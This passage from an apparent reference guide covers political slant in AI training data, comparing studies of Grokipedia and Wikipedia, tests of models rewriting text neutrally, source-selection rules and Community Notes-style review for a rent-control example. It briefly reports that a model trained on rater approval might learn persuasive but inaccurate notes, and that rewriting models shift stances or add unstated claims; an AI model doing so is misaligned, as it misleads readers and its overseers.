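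The two encyclopedias also seemed to favour different politicians. The researchers used experts' assessments of each politician's party to measure political positions. On Grokipedia, politicians whose parties were one standard deviation further right on economics received ratings 0.22 points higher on average. On Wikipedia there was no measurable difference. Greater party support for gay rights lowered the rating by about 0.10 points on Grokipedia and raised it by 0.08 on Wikipedia. Like Rozado's study, the audit doesn't compare the articles with reliable sources' coverage of these people.

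A newer study, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026), suggests that Grokipedia does more than simply favour the right. It compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians, using a classifier to estimate whether each sentence's writer supported conservatives or liberals. For example, both encyclopedias report that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law restricting abortion, but Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier rated Grokipedia's sentence almost certain to come from a supporter of conservatives, and Wikipedia's almost certain not to.

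For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers compared these results with a score based on voting records, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. The difference between the two encyclopedias was roughly

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score.

The biography of a conservative with a score of 0.5 therefore shifts right by about 0.18, that of a liberal at −0.5 shifts left by about 0.05, and that of someone near −0.3 doesn't move. This helps explain why Republicans' biographies moved clearly to the right while Democrats' hardly moved on average. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may be writing about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They found no sign that Grok gave extra help to candidates in races where Musk's campaign group had spent money.

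This seems to conflict with the audit's finding that Grokipedia is less favourable to socially liberal politicians, but the studies measured different things in different countries. Koch and Posztos's classifier also can't reliably distinguish taking a side from describing a politician's position. Both studies did find that a politician's ideology affects the text more on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia.

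### A list of trusted sites is a choice of viewpoint

Grokipedia's record suggests that dropping an agreed source list doesn't remove the slant. The model still has to choose sources, and how it chooses them is harder to examine than a public discussion among editors.

Dataset builders face the same choice when they decide which websites may supply answers. Suppose a developer collects the 100 newspaper articles about the rent law and keeps only those from the six papers that survived both disputes. The dataset goes from an even split to 42 articles for view A and 18 for view B. Checking each answer against its source page would not reveal the change, but comparing the answers with the 40 discarded articles would.

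Copying Wikipedia's list would not avoid the problem, because it would adopt the judgement of one group of editors at one moment. The version that Triedman and Mantzarlis used covered only 880 websites. Other language editions judge sources differently, and the Persian edition, for example, relies heavily on Iranian state media. A list of permitted web addresses would also lose the original list's conditions, such as the dates for CNET and the exception for the ADL.

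The list of excluded sites affects whose account of a dispute the assistant learns, even if the developer has a good reason for every exclusion, such as a newspaper's record of inventing quotations. Anyone judging the dataset needs to see which sites the developer left out, as well as which ones supplied the answers.

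## Having a model rewrite slanted text neutrally

A developer who doesn't want to exclude publishers could keep their pages and have a language model reword them neutrally. A model can rewrite millions of passages cheaply, and some pipelines already have a rewriting step, like the one Nguyen and colleagues used to make web passages sound like an assistant. Adding "write neutrally" to the instructions would be easy. If this worked, the dataset would keep the information on a campaign group's page without the campaigning. Tests suggest that models can tone down loaded wording, but also that they make many unneeded changes and can introduce a slant of their own.

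### Finding and fixing slanted sentences

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sentences that Wikipedia editors had changed for breaking the site's neutrality rule. Each sentence came with the editor's correction, so the researchers could compare the models' decisions with the editor's.

GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium labelled sentences as biased or neutral. Half the sentences were originals and half were corrections, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The models averaged 58%. GPT-4 achieved the best result, 64% on about 90 sentences, after seeing worked examples with reasoning. Including Wikipedia's policy in the prompt made no significant difference.

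The models also made different kinds of errors. ChatGPT 3.5 labeled too many sentences biased (83% when it was given no examples), while Mistral-Medium labeled too many neutral. GPT-4 made both errors about equally often. Developers who filtered text using the same written rule would therefore get different datasets depending on which model they used.

Strong words often misled the models. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a "hypocrite". GPT-4 labelled the sentence biased for stating an opinion as fact, although the sentence attributed the opinion to the advertisement. A filter that made this mistake would remove some of the properly attributed claims that a careful developer wants to keep.

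Next, GPT-4 rewrote 200 of the biased sentences. It removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed. Not counting common words such as "the", it added or removed about 14 words per sentence, and the editors about four. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 mostly added them. Telling it to change as little as possible raised the share of its deletions that matched the editors', but it then missed more of the words they had removed.

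Two of the researchers checked 48 rewrites by hand and found no invented facts. The most common unnecessary additions were hedges and mentions of another side. Some of GPT-4's edits were arguably better than the editors'. For example, an editor changed the claim that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions to "treats", while GPT-4 changed it to "claims to treat" in one version.

The researchers also showed pairs of rewrites to 147 American crowdworkers without saying who wrote each one. The crowdworkers judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. They weren't Wikipedia editors, and smoother prose may have seemed fairer to them. They also saw only one sentence at a time, so they couldn't tell whether it left out another view.

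Because the models were poor at finding slanted sentences, a developer might have a model rewrite every passage, but the neutral passages would then get the extra hedges and additions too.

### Results on newer models

Newer models can fix many sentences once an editor has pointed out a problem. In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) collected 107 sentences from a noticeboard where Wikipedia editors discuss possible breaches of the neutrality policy. They split the policy into more than a hundred short rules and had two models rewrite the sentences with different amounts of guidance. A separate model judged whether each rewrite fixed the problem the editor had described.

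| Guidance | Fixed by DeepSeek-V4 | Fixed by Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the policy | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| All the rules | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Only the rules that applied to the sentence | 68.2% | 64.5% |

Written rules clearly helped here, though they had not helped the older models detect bias. Using only the applicable rules was little better than using all of them, with a gain of about five sentences for DeepSeek and two for Qwen. About a third of the sentences still had the original problem after the best treatment. The rewrites that followed the rules also preserved less of the original content. On a scale from 1 to 5, Qwen's preservation score fell from 4.94 with no rules to 3.70 with the applicable ones.

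Recognising slant remains difficult for newer models. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, label 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the reference labels 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. All the commercial models used the centre label too often. When the researchers asked for centrist summaries, Gemini 3 Pro labelled at least 89% of each model's summaries centrist. But Gemini also overused the centre label, so some of those summaries may have kept a slant that it missed.

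Models also still differ in how they rate neutrality. In the audit by Vlahos and colleagues, all four models gave the same rating to only 34% of the Wikipedia articles and 14% of the Grokipedia ones. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, but none of these studies tested them.

### Training a model to write neutral answers

A developer can also train a model to answer neutrally. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) did this with just 300 examples in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Four writers from different countries and religions wrote questions and answers on 89 topics that are controversial in the United States, such as the drinking age. They criticised each other's drafts, and some phoned relatives with opposing views to understand those views better. They also wrote one-sided answers so that the model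 could learn from bad examples. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 5, and answers averaging 3 or more counted as neutral.

The researchers trained Google's PaLM 2 in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned it on the 132 best answers.
2. They trained a reward model on all 300 answers to predict the human ratings.
3. They used reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring PaLM 2's new answers.

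In each step they trained only a few million added parameters and left the rest of the model unchanged, which makes better use of a small dataset. They compared this with training the whole model and with instructing the model to be neutral without training it. The table gives the results for 300 questions on 30 topics that were not in the training data. Every method in the table included the instruction to be neutral.

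| Method | Neutral answers | Answers with supporting details | Oversimplified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 79.7% | 30.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning, whole model | 92.3% | 53.7% | 53.3% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whole model | 95.0% | 62.9% | 38.2% |
| Fine-tuning, added parameters only | 97.7% | 66.0% | 31.3% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, added parameters only | 99.3% | 86.0% | 9.3% |

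Fine-tuning the added parameters alone produced neutral answers to 97.06% of all 1,190 test questions, including those on familiar topics. Adding reinforcement learning raised the share to 99.08%. When the researchers skipped fine-tuning, reinforcement learning produced neutral answers to only 84.3% of the questions on new topics.

Another model, Gemini 1.5, rated all these answers. Its ratings had matched the human verdict on 95% of the 300 training examples, so a difference of two points between the best methods means little. The gains in detail and nuance are more convincing because they are much larger. However, Gemini was given only the question and the answer, so it could not check whether the details were true or whether each view got the space it deserved. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their model's answers sometimes contain invented facts.

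Their definition of neutrality also differs from Wikipedia's. They allow a widespread moral position to count as much as peer-reviewed research, because they want readers to understand why people disagree. This suits moral questions, such as what a city owes its tenants, better than factual ones, such as how many flats a rent law removed from the market. They leave open what the right definition is and where the perspectives should come from.

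The 300 examples probably taught PaLM 2 how to structure an answer, by setting out the main positions and supporting each one. On a new topic it had no sources to read, so what it wrote about each position came from its earlier training, along with any slant in that training.

### What rewriting can repair on the landlords' page

The answer built from the landlords' page reads: "Rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. Owners who cannot earn a market return sell up or stop making repairs." A good rewrite might be: "A landlords' association says that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. It says that owners sell their properties or stop making repairs when the law keeps rents below market levels."

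This version restores the attribution and drops "cannot earn a market return", a phrase that invites sympathy for the owners. But the rewriting model can name the association only if the software gives it the name of the site. If it received only the passage, it would have to write something vague such as "some people say", or invent a source, as the rewriting model did in the Apple press release.

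The rewrite still omits the academic review, in which estimates of this effect varied widely between cities, and the finding that tenants in controlled flats move less often. Rewording can't supply either finding, because neither is on the landlords' page. A model might add them from memory, but a grounding check might then reject the answer.

Tone is easier for a model to correct than due weight, because the model can find a loaded word in the passage but can't find a view that was left out. Ashkinaze and colleagues used sentences that had only problems of language, and Sun and colleagues kept only cases where the problem lay in a single sentence. High scores on these tests are therefore not evidence that a model can balance an answer.

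The same caution applies to claims that a tool removes a certain percentage of bias. *AutoJourn* (2026), a system for automated journalism, reports a 91.5% reduction in bias on a test set made partly of Wikipedia editors' corrections. On such a measure, the landlords' answer could count as a complete success once it lost all its loaded words, even if it still presented only one side of the argument.

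### When every page gets the same slant

Thousands of publishers have different slants, which partly cancel out across a dataset. A rewriting model's slant doesn't cancel out, because the same model rewrites every page. A simple formula shows the effect. Suppose each page has a stance x between −1 (against a policy) and 1 (in favour), and the model pulls it part of the way towards its own idea of neutral, m:

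new stance = (1 − k)x + km,

where k is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. In an invented example, half of the pages stand at −0.6 and half at 0.6, so they average zero. If m is 0.2 and k is 0.5, the first group moves to −0.2 and the second to 0.4. The average is now 0.1, and the gap between the two sides has halved from 1.2 to 0.6. The dataset has acquired a lean that none of the publishers intended, and the disagreement looks milder than it is.

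Something similar happens when models edit essays. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and then revised themselves. Three models revised the original drafts using a human expert's comments. The researchers converted each draft into numbers that represent its meaning and compared the drafts before and after revision. The students' changes were small and went in many directions, while the models' changes were larger and mostly went in the same direction.

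This happened even when a model was asked only to make minimal edits or correct the grammar. In the paper's examples, essays became more favourable to self-driving cars. One student had concluded that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits and that America was perhaps not ready. After a grammar edit by Claude Haiku, the essay said America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and "truly reap their advantages".

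The models also replaced personal experience with impersonal argument. Even when told to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) likewise found that personal stories became much more alike after models rewrote them. In a housing dataset, a tenant's account of a rent increase could read like a statement from the landlords' association.

It is hard to predict which way a particular model will shift a text. Kennedy and colleagues found that models tended towards the centre. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found the opposite when it gave models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles to summarise together. Centrist content made up only 4% to 22% of the summaries, rather than the expected third, and Llama 3 models leaned to the right. The studies used different tasks and judged the summaries differently, so both results could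 be correct. A developer would have to test the actual model, with the actual instructions, on the kind of text it will rewrite.

### How to check the rewriting model

The most direct check is to measure the stances of a few hundred passages on one dispute, such as one between tenants and landlords, before and after rewriting. A change in the average stance would show that the rewriting favors one side, and a smaller spread would show that it understates the disagreement. Including equally strong passages from each side would show whether the model softens the tenants' claims more than the landlords'. Running the same passages through another company's model would show which changes depend on the choice of model.

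The sample should also contain text that needs no correction, because otherwise a model that hedges everything could look very successful. The test of *UnBias-Plus* (2026), a tool that detects and rewrites biased phrases, used 175 biased and 175 unbiased passages and scored the tool on avoiding needless edits.

People have to help judge the rewrites. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had OpenAI's o3-mini replace emotive words in ten headlines and summaries from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. The change made no significant difference to how biased or trustworthy 176 conservative readers found the text. The researchers then had six models simulate the same readers, matched for age, politics and other traits, and all six wrongly predicted clear improvements.

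In a second experiment, o3-mini was allowed to rephrase whole sentences, and conservatives did then find the headlines more trustworthy. But it was told to match a conservative style of communication rather than a neutral one. One original headline said a White House order would make it easier for businesses to discriminate when hiring. The new version said the White House "intends to simplify hiring regulations", a purpose that appeared in neither the original headline nor its summary. Reviewers from both sides should compare the rewrite with the original, because a version they trust more may be less accurate.

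### Is one known standard better than thousands of unknown ones?

Someone could accept all this and still prefer rewriting because it is easier to check. Every web page already reflects somebody's idea of what is fair, and nobody can examine the standards of thousands of publishers. A rewriting step has one set of instructions and one model, which outsiders can test. If they find that it favours landlords, the developer can change the instructions and run the step again. UnBias-Plus also records each phrase it changes, the type of bias, the reason and the replacement, so a reviewer can search for all changes of one kind.

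This is a good argument for rewriting tone, but only if the developer keeps the original passages and the exact version of the model. Publishing the instructions is not enough, because the models Ashkinaze and colleagues tested made opposite errors under the same written rule. A model's recorded reasons can also be wrong, as GPT-4's was about the "hypocrite" sentence. Outsiders most need the measured changes in stance, with samples of the text before and after rewriting.

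The argument is weaker when applied to due weight, because even a complete record of changes to the landlords' page would not show that the academic review was missing.

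## Choosing sources, keeping attribution and setting the balance

Rewriting one page can't supply the views that page leaves out, so someone has to compare several pages before writing an answer. The procedure below does this only for contested topics, because doing it for a whole dataset would cost far too much. Nobody appears to have tested all seven steps together, and the evidence for individual steps ranges from experiments to common sense.

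| Step | What it limits | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the contested topics | Disputes that pass as routine facts | Checking false alarms | Borrowed from encyclopedias |
| 2. Record each page's origin and copies | Lost attribution, and one source counted many times | Storage and text matching | Plausible |
| 3. Choose sources by a stated rule | Accidental slant from crawling and filtering | Licences, and arguments about the rule | Borrowed from encyclopedias |
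| 4. Build each answer from several sources | Omission | More reading and computing per answer | Borrowed from encyclopedias, with some experimental support |
| 5. Attribute contested claims | Opinions stated as fact | Longer, sometimes clumsy answers | Borrowed from encyclopedias |
| 6. Have people who disagree review the answers | Slants that the developer's team doesn't notice | Reviewers' time, and good answers lost | Field data and simulations from social media |
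| 7. Publish the record | Slants that outsiders can't detect | Documentation, and exposure to criticism | Plausible |

### Finding the disputes and tracing the copies

To find disputed topics, a developer can start with Wikipedia's edit wars in each language the dataset covers, then add topics from websites that help voters choose a party. A model can then search the dataset for question-and-answer pairs on those topics. Scanning at this scale is practical, since Zhu and colleagues ran a safety classifier over their million questions and flagged 4.32% of them, mostly for specialised advice. But a safety classifier would probably pass a one-sided answer about rent control, so the developer needs one that detects disputed topics.

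A person reviewing the pairs a classifier flags as contested would spend most of their time on false alarms. Yasseri and colleagues classed about 0.4% of Wikipedia articles as controversial. If the same share of a million pairs were contested, a classifier that found all 4,000 but also flagged 1% of the other pairs would add 9,960 false alarms. At 30 seconds each, reviewing all 13,960 would take about 116 hours. A stricter classifier would save some of that time, but any dispute it missed would be left out of every later step.

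For each passage on a contested topic, the developer should store the web address, publisher, date and a copy of the whole page. This information has to stay with the passage through every later step. Tagging the passage only as web text isn't enough.

Developers often delete near-duplicates to make training more efficient, as Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*. On a contested topic, they should also keep a list of what they deleted, so they can count a press release and all its copies as one source.

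Deleting similar pages can also remove a viewpoint. Some methods compare pages by numerical representations of their content, which may be similar for a page supporting rent control and a page opposing it because both discuss the same flats, laws and landlords. The developer should therefore check whether a sample of the deleted pages repeat the ones that remain.

### Choosing sources by a stated rule

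Using whatever a crawler collects is itself a choice of sources. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked which of 3,668 news outlets disallowed OpenAI's training crawler, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of each outlet's politics and reliability. They found that 58.0% of neutral outlets disallowed it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. So did 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

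Suppose a developer starts with 100 outlets of each political type and respects these blocks. About 42 neutral, 80 left-leaning and 96 right-leaning outlets would remain, so neutral outlets' share of the total would fall from 33% to 19% before any quality filter runs. Real datasets may already show this effect. Between FineWeb's 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, though blocking may not be the only reason.

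The developer can ask for permission or pay for a licence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that publishers including the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers while refusing other companies'. Smaller developers may not be able to afford licences, in which case they should at least record which publishers are missing.

The rule itself should depend on the kind of statement:

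- For factual claims, use research reviews, individual studies and official statistics before campaign material.
- For an organisation's position, use its own page.
- For questions of value, use a page from each organised side, and look for people whom neither side represents.

It's better to write the rule before finding out which side each source supports, because it's tempting to adjust it afterwards until the result looks right. People will still argue about it. Wikipedia's editors took two months to settle one organisation's standing, and a developer with a deadline will have to decide faster and accept more mistakes.

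### Four targets for balance

Good sources don't settle how much space each view should get. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable.
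- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone specifies it.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

The four usual targets for balance fit roughly into this scheme. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which 14 sources found that a rent law reduced the number of flats, five found no effect and one found an increase.

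| Target | Kind of pluralism | What a user would read |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Overton | Three views, each with a third of the answer |
| Weight by reliable sources | Overton, with the support for each view | Most studies find a reduction, some find no effect and one finds an increase |
| Weight by public opinion | Distributional | One view, chosen as often as residents hold it |
| Adapting to the user | Steerable | The view that fits what the assistant knows about the user |

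Equal space is easy to check and can suit a moral dispute with two main positions. On factual questions it creates false balance, because a position backed by one study gets as much space as one backed by 14. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that an Overton-pluralistic model can create false balance if its makers misjudge which answers are reasonable. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that the models of 2024 struggled to do so.

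Their definition counts an answer as "reasonable" if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it, so a popular belief about housing supply could qualify without evidence. A developer could avoid this by requiring evidence for factual claims and using popular support only for judgements of value. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model to offer several perspectives, but such training doesn't determine which perspectives belong in the answer.

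Weighting viewpoints by their support in reliable sources avoids giving a third of the answer to a single study. The main objection, familiar from the disputes over Wikipedia's source list, is that this gives a lot of power to whoever decides which sources are reliable. This weighting also can't settle questions of value.

Matching answers to public opinion has a democratic appeal, but Sorensen and colleagues point out that a general assistant has no obvious population to match and that many questions have no polling data. Common views would also come up more often, even harmful ones. Matching a population also doesn't inform users about it. If 70% of residents support rent control, a distributional model would argue for it to about seven users in ten and against it to the other three, and none of them would learn that residents disagree. This kind of model is more useful for simulating a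 survey, since an ordinary answer can just report the poll.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation, or adapting answers to the user, as a form of steerable pluralism. This makes sense when a user asks for the landlords' best arguments. It is much harder to defend when the assistant guesses the user's politics and tells each person what they already believe. Such guesses are possible even if the user never mentions politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that models could infer people's politics from posts on general topics, even after the researchers had removed the texts that their classifier considered political.

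For a default training answer, weighting by reliable sources works best of the four approaches for factual claims. On values, the answer can set out the main positions without ranking them, and should adapt only when a user asks. This doesn't require the dataset as a whole to contain equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing content. Ceron and colleagues explicitly don't argue for equal balance, because giving every opinion the same opportunity could include defences of Nazism.

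### Combining sources and naming who holds each view

The person or model writing the answer should have all the chosen passages at once. A grounding check should then compare each sentence with the whole set of passages. A rule that 80% of the answer must be copied text will probably have to be dropped, because an answer that describes a disagreement needs sentences that no single page contains.

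Some experimental evidence supports including both sides. Liu and colleagues removed a political lean from a model by fine-tuning it on a roughly even mixture of one-sided answers. It isn't known whether describing the disagreement within each answer works better. The tests with rival countries' state media also suggested that including opposing sources doesn't guarantee accuracy.

A training answer should attribute a claim if reliable sources disagree about it or only an interested party makes it. The attribution should make any interest clear, so "a landlords' association" is better than "housing experts". Settled facts need no attribution. These rules follow encyclopedia practice. No study appears to have tested whether attribution in training answers makes a model less likely to adopt the attributed view.

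### Review by people who usually disagree

A team that agrees about rent control may not notice a slant in its own answers. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, has a large-scale method for avoiding this problem. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. At first the system accepted a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful, so a large enough majority could push through notes that only its own side liked. In February 2022 X replaced this rule with a model that predicts each rating as

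rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

μ is a constant for all ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and iₙ is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints by the note's position. The software estimates these positions from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for the ratings and iₙ stays low, but if both sides like it, only iₙ can account for them, so iₙ rises. In the basic version, a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 to appear under the post.

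Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after the change. The estimated positions of raters and notes became less divided into two camps, although the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 0.32 to 0.39. Fewer notes received a decision under the new rule. Independent evaluators gave 80 notes from the later period an average score of 28.8, compared with 15.5 for 80 earlier ones, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.155). Other things on the platform changed over the same months, so the study can't prove that the rule caused any of these differences.

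Requiring agreement excludes some accurate text. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites a report in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation failed to win enough agreement. The simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) suggest that a small panel might do better. When all 2,000 simulated raters rated every note, the algorithm wrongly held back only about 1% of helpful notes. In larger simulations of 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, it held back more than 40% under every condition tested. A developer with a dozen reviewers can likewise have each of them rate every answer.

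It also matters which disagreement the panel represents. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. X's model allows for only one division. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. A panel made up only of tenants and landlords has a similar limitation, so a rent control panel should also include people who are looking for a flat and have neither a home nor property to let.

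A small panel can use a simpler rule instead of the full model, ranking each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains this rule and describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. In the invented example below, six landlords and three tenants review two drafts.

| Draft | Landlords who approve | Tenants who approve | Approval overall | Approval in the less favourable group |
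|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 78% | 33% |
| Second | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 67% | 67% |

A majority vote would choose the first draft, while the simpler rule would choose the second. With only three tenants, one changed vote moves their figure by 33 points, so the developer should read the objections as well as count the votes. A group can also reject a true sentence because it is unwelcome, so reviewers who dispute a fact should have to cite a source. They should be able to block an answer for unfair wording or a missing view without one.

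The reviewers can use a short form. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged each note's context, fairness, relevance, readability and sources before giving it an overall score. Fairness and sources are the most useful of these for a training answer. The form should also include a question about which view is missing, because a reviewer could otherwise give a one-sided answer full marks.

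Models can reduce the work by writing drafts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had a model write 1,614 notes on X and compared them with human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all found the model's notes more helpful on average, though the advantage was smallest among right-leaning raters. A model can evidently write text that people with opposing views accept, at least in short notes with sources.

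Developers can also use the ratings to train the model. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed rewarding a model for notes that a wide range of raters would probably find helpful. They warned that it might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or adopt a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. The Community Notes team has since trained a version of Grok on past notes and ratings. According to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, the system that includes it wrote 52% of the notes X showed in June 2026 while using 22% of the raters' effort. The system also filters and deletes its own weak notes, so the figures don't show how much the training contributed. They don't measure accuracy either, so people should still check a model's drafts against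 the sources.

### Rent control, from five pages to one answer

The invented example below uses the three pages from the beginning of this reference and adds two more, one from an estate agent and one from the housing department of the imaginary city of Marbury. The question is "What are the effects of rent control?"

| Source | Passage | Use in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants' group | Rent control keeps families where they belong. Without it, landlords drive out the nurses and teachers who hold a neighbourhood together. | The tenants' priority, with attribution and without "drive out" |
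| Landlords' association | The association says that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. Owners who cannot earn a market return sell up or stop making repairs. | The owners' priority and the claim about repairs, both with attribution |
| Estate agent | Owners who cannot earn a market return sell up or stop making repairs. | None, because it copies the landlords' page |
| Academic review | Most of the studies we reviewed find that tenants in controlled flats move less often. Several find that owners take flats off the rental market, though estimates vary widely between cities. | The main source on both effects |
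| Marbury housing department | The register listed 41,000 rented flats when rent control began and 39,400 two years later. | A local figure, with a warning about its cause |

Two of the five pages mention repairs, so counting pages would give that claim 40% of the weight. But the estate agent copied the landlords, and the review summarises many studies, so the pages shouldn't count equally. The developer puts the research first and gives the repairs claim one sentence. Marbury's register shows a fall of 1,600 flats, or about 4%, but not whether rent control caused it. The developer gives each side's values half a sentence, because neither the review nor the register is evidence of whose priorities should come first.

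The finished answer reads:

> Most studies in one academic review found that tenants in rent-controlled flats move less often. Several found that owners took flats off the rental market, though estimates varied widely between cities. In Marbury, the number of registered rented flats fell by about 4% in the two years after rent control began, but the register doesn't show why. A landlords' association says that owners who can't earn a market return also stop making repairs, a claim the review did not examine. A tenants' group cares most about keeping families in their neighbourhoods, while the landlords' association cares most about a market return for owners.

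The statement that the review did not examine repairs can't come from the passage alone. Someone had to open the whole review and look, which is one reason to save complete pages. The record keeps this and the other decisions:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pages used | Tenants' group, landlords' association, academic review and housing department, each with its address, date and saved copy |
| Copies | One estate agent's page, counted with the landlords' association |
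| Source rule | Research and official statistics for effects, each organisation's own page for its position |
| Weight | Research first, one sentence on repairs, half a sentence for each side's priority |
| Extra check | A member of staff read the full review and found nothing about repairs |
| Known gap | No page describes people who are looking for a flat |
| Approval | Tenants 3 of 3, landlords 2 of 3, people looking for a flat 2 of 3 |
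| Objections | A landlord wanted the Marbury figure first. A person looking for a flat said the answer ignores waiting times. |
| Next review | When the academic review has a new edition |

The developer rejected the landlord's request because one city's figure is weaker evidence than a review of many studies. The objection about waiting times was good, but a search found no page on the subject that met the source rule, so the answer still has a gap, though readers of the record will know about it.

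An answer like this could easily take a few hours of people's time. At three hours each, the 4,000 contested pairs in the earlier estimate would take 12,000 hours. A developer would probably merge pairs with the same question, write answers like this for the most common disputes and leave the rest out of the dataset.

### Publishing the record

The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The template for this summary, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), is meant to provide a "common minimal baseline". The EU's rules for these models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according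 to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The summary has to cover every stage of training, including post-training, so web-derived instruction data falls within its scope. But according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, small and medium-sized providers need to list only the top 5% of the internet domains they scraped, or 1,000 domains if that is fewer. Providers can also describe some private third-party datasets in general terms if their use isn't publicly known.

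These summaries will show little about whose views on a particular dispute were used. If a small provider scraped 20,000 domains, it would list the 1,000 that supplied the most text. A tenants' group's two-page website would almost certainly not be among them. Even a complete list of domains wouldn't show which passages the developer discarded, how much weight each view received or whether an answer named its source.

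To let outsiders judge the dataset, a developer should also publish the source rule, the excluded websites, the number of passages on each side before and after every step, and the record for each contested answer. A sample of rejected answers would help critics check whether the reviewers were fair. Ceron and colleagues similarly argue that documentation lets people trace a model's behaviour to its data even if the data isn't neutral.

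Publishing also has risks. Campaign groups could study the source rule and write pages to satisfy it. Copyright may prevent the developer from sharing saved pages, in which case the record can give addresses and short extracts. Reviewers may face pressure over an unpopular decision, so the record should give totals for each group and leave out names.

### Would it be simpler to remove political text?

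A developer could avoid most of this work by deleting every document that a classifier labels as strongly political. The loss may seem small, since Ceron and colleagues' classifier labelled only 6.0% of documents in Dolma 3 and 2.6% in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data as left- or right-leaning.

Those documents contain knowledge as well as opinion, on subjects such as the workings of the American federal government, climate protection and relations with China. Affordable housing was a topic more typical of the left-leaning documents, so a filter might remove many of the pages that explain how rent control works. The assistant would then have less information about a subject people ask about, all of it from whichever pages the filter missed.

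The filter could also create a slant. On news articles, Ceron and colleagues' classifier recognised 59% of the left-leaning documents and 75% of the right-leaning ones. If the filter removed exactly the documents it recognised from a corpus containing 1,000 of each, it would leave 410 left-leaning documents and 250 right-leaning ones, a ratio of 1.64 to 1.

Removing political pairs from a question-and-answer dataset would probably reduce a model's knowledge less than removing political text from its pretraining data, because most of that knowledge comes from pretraining. But removing only the pairs would leave any political lean in the base model uncorrected.

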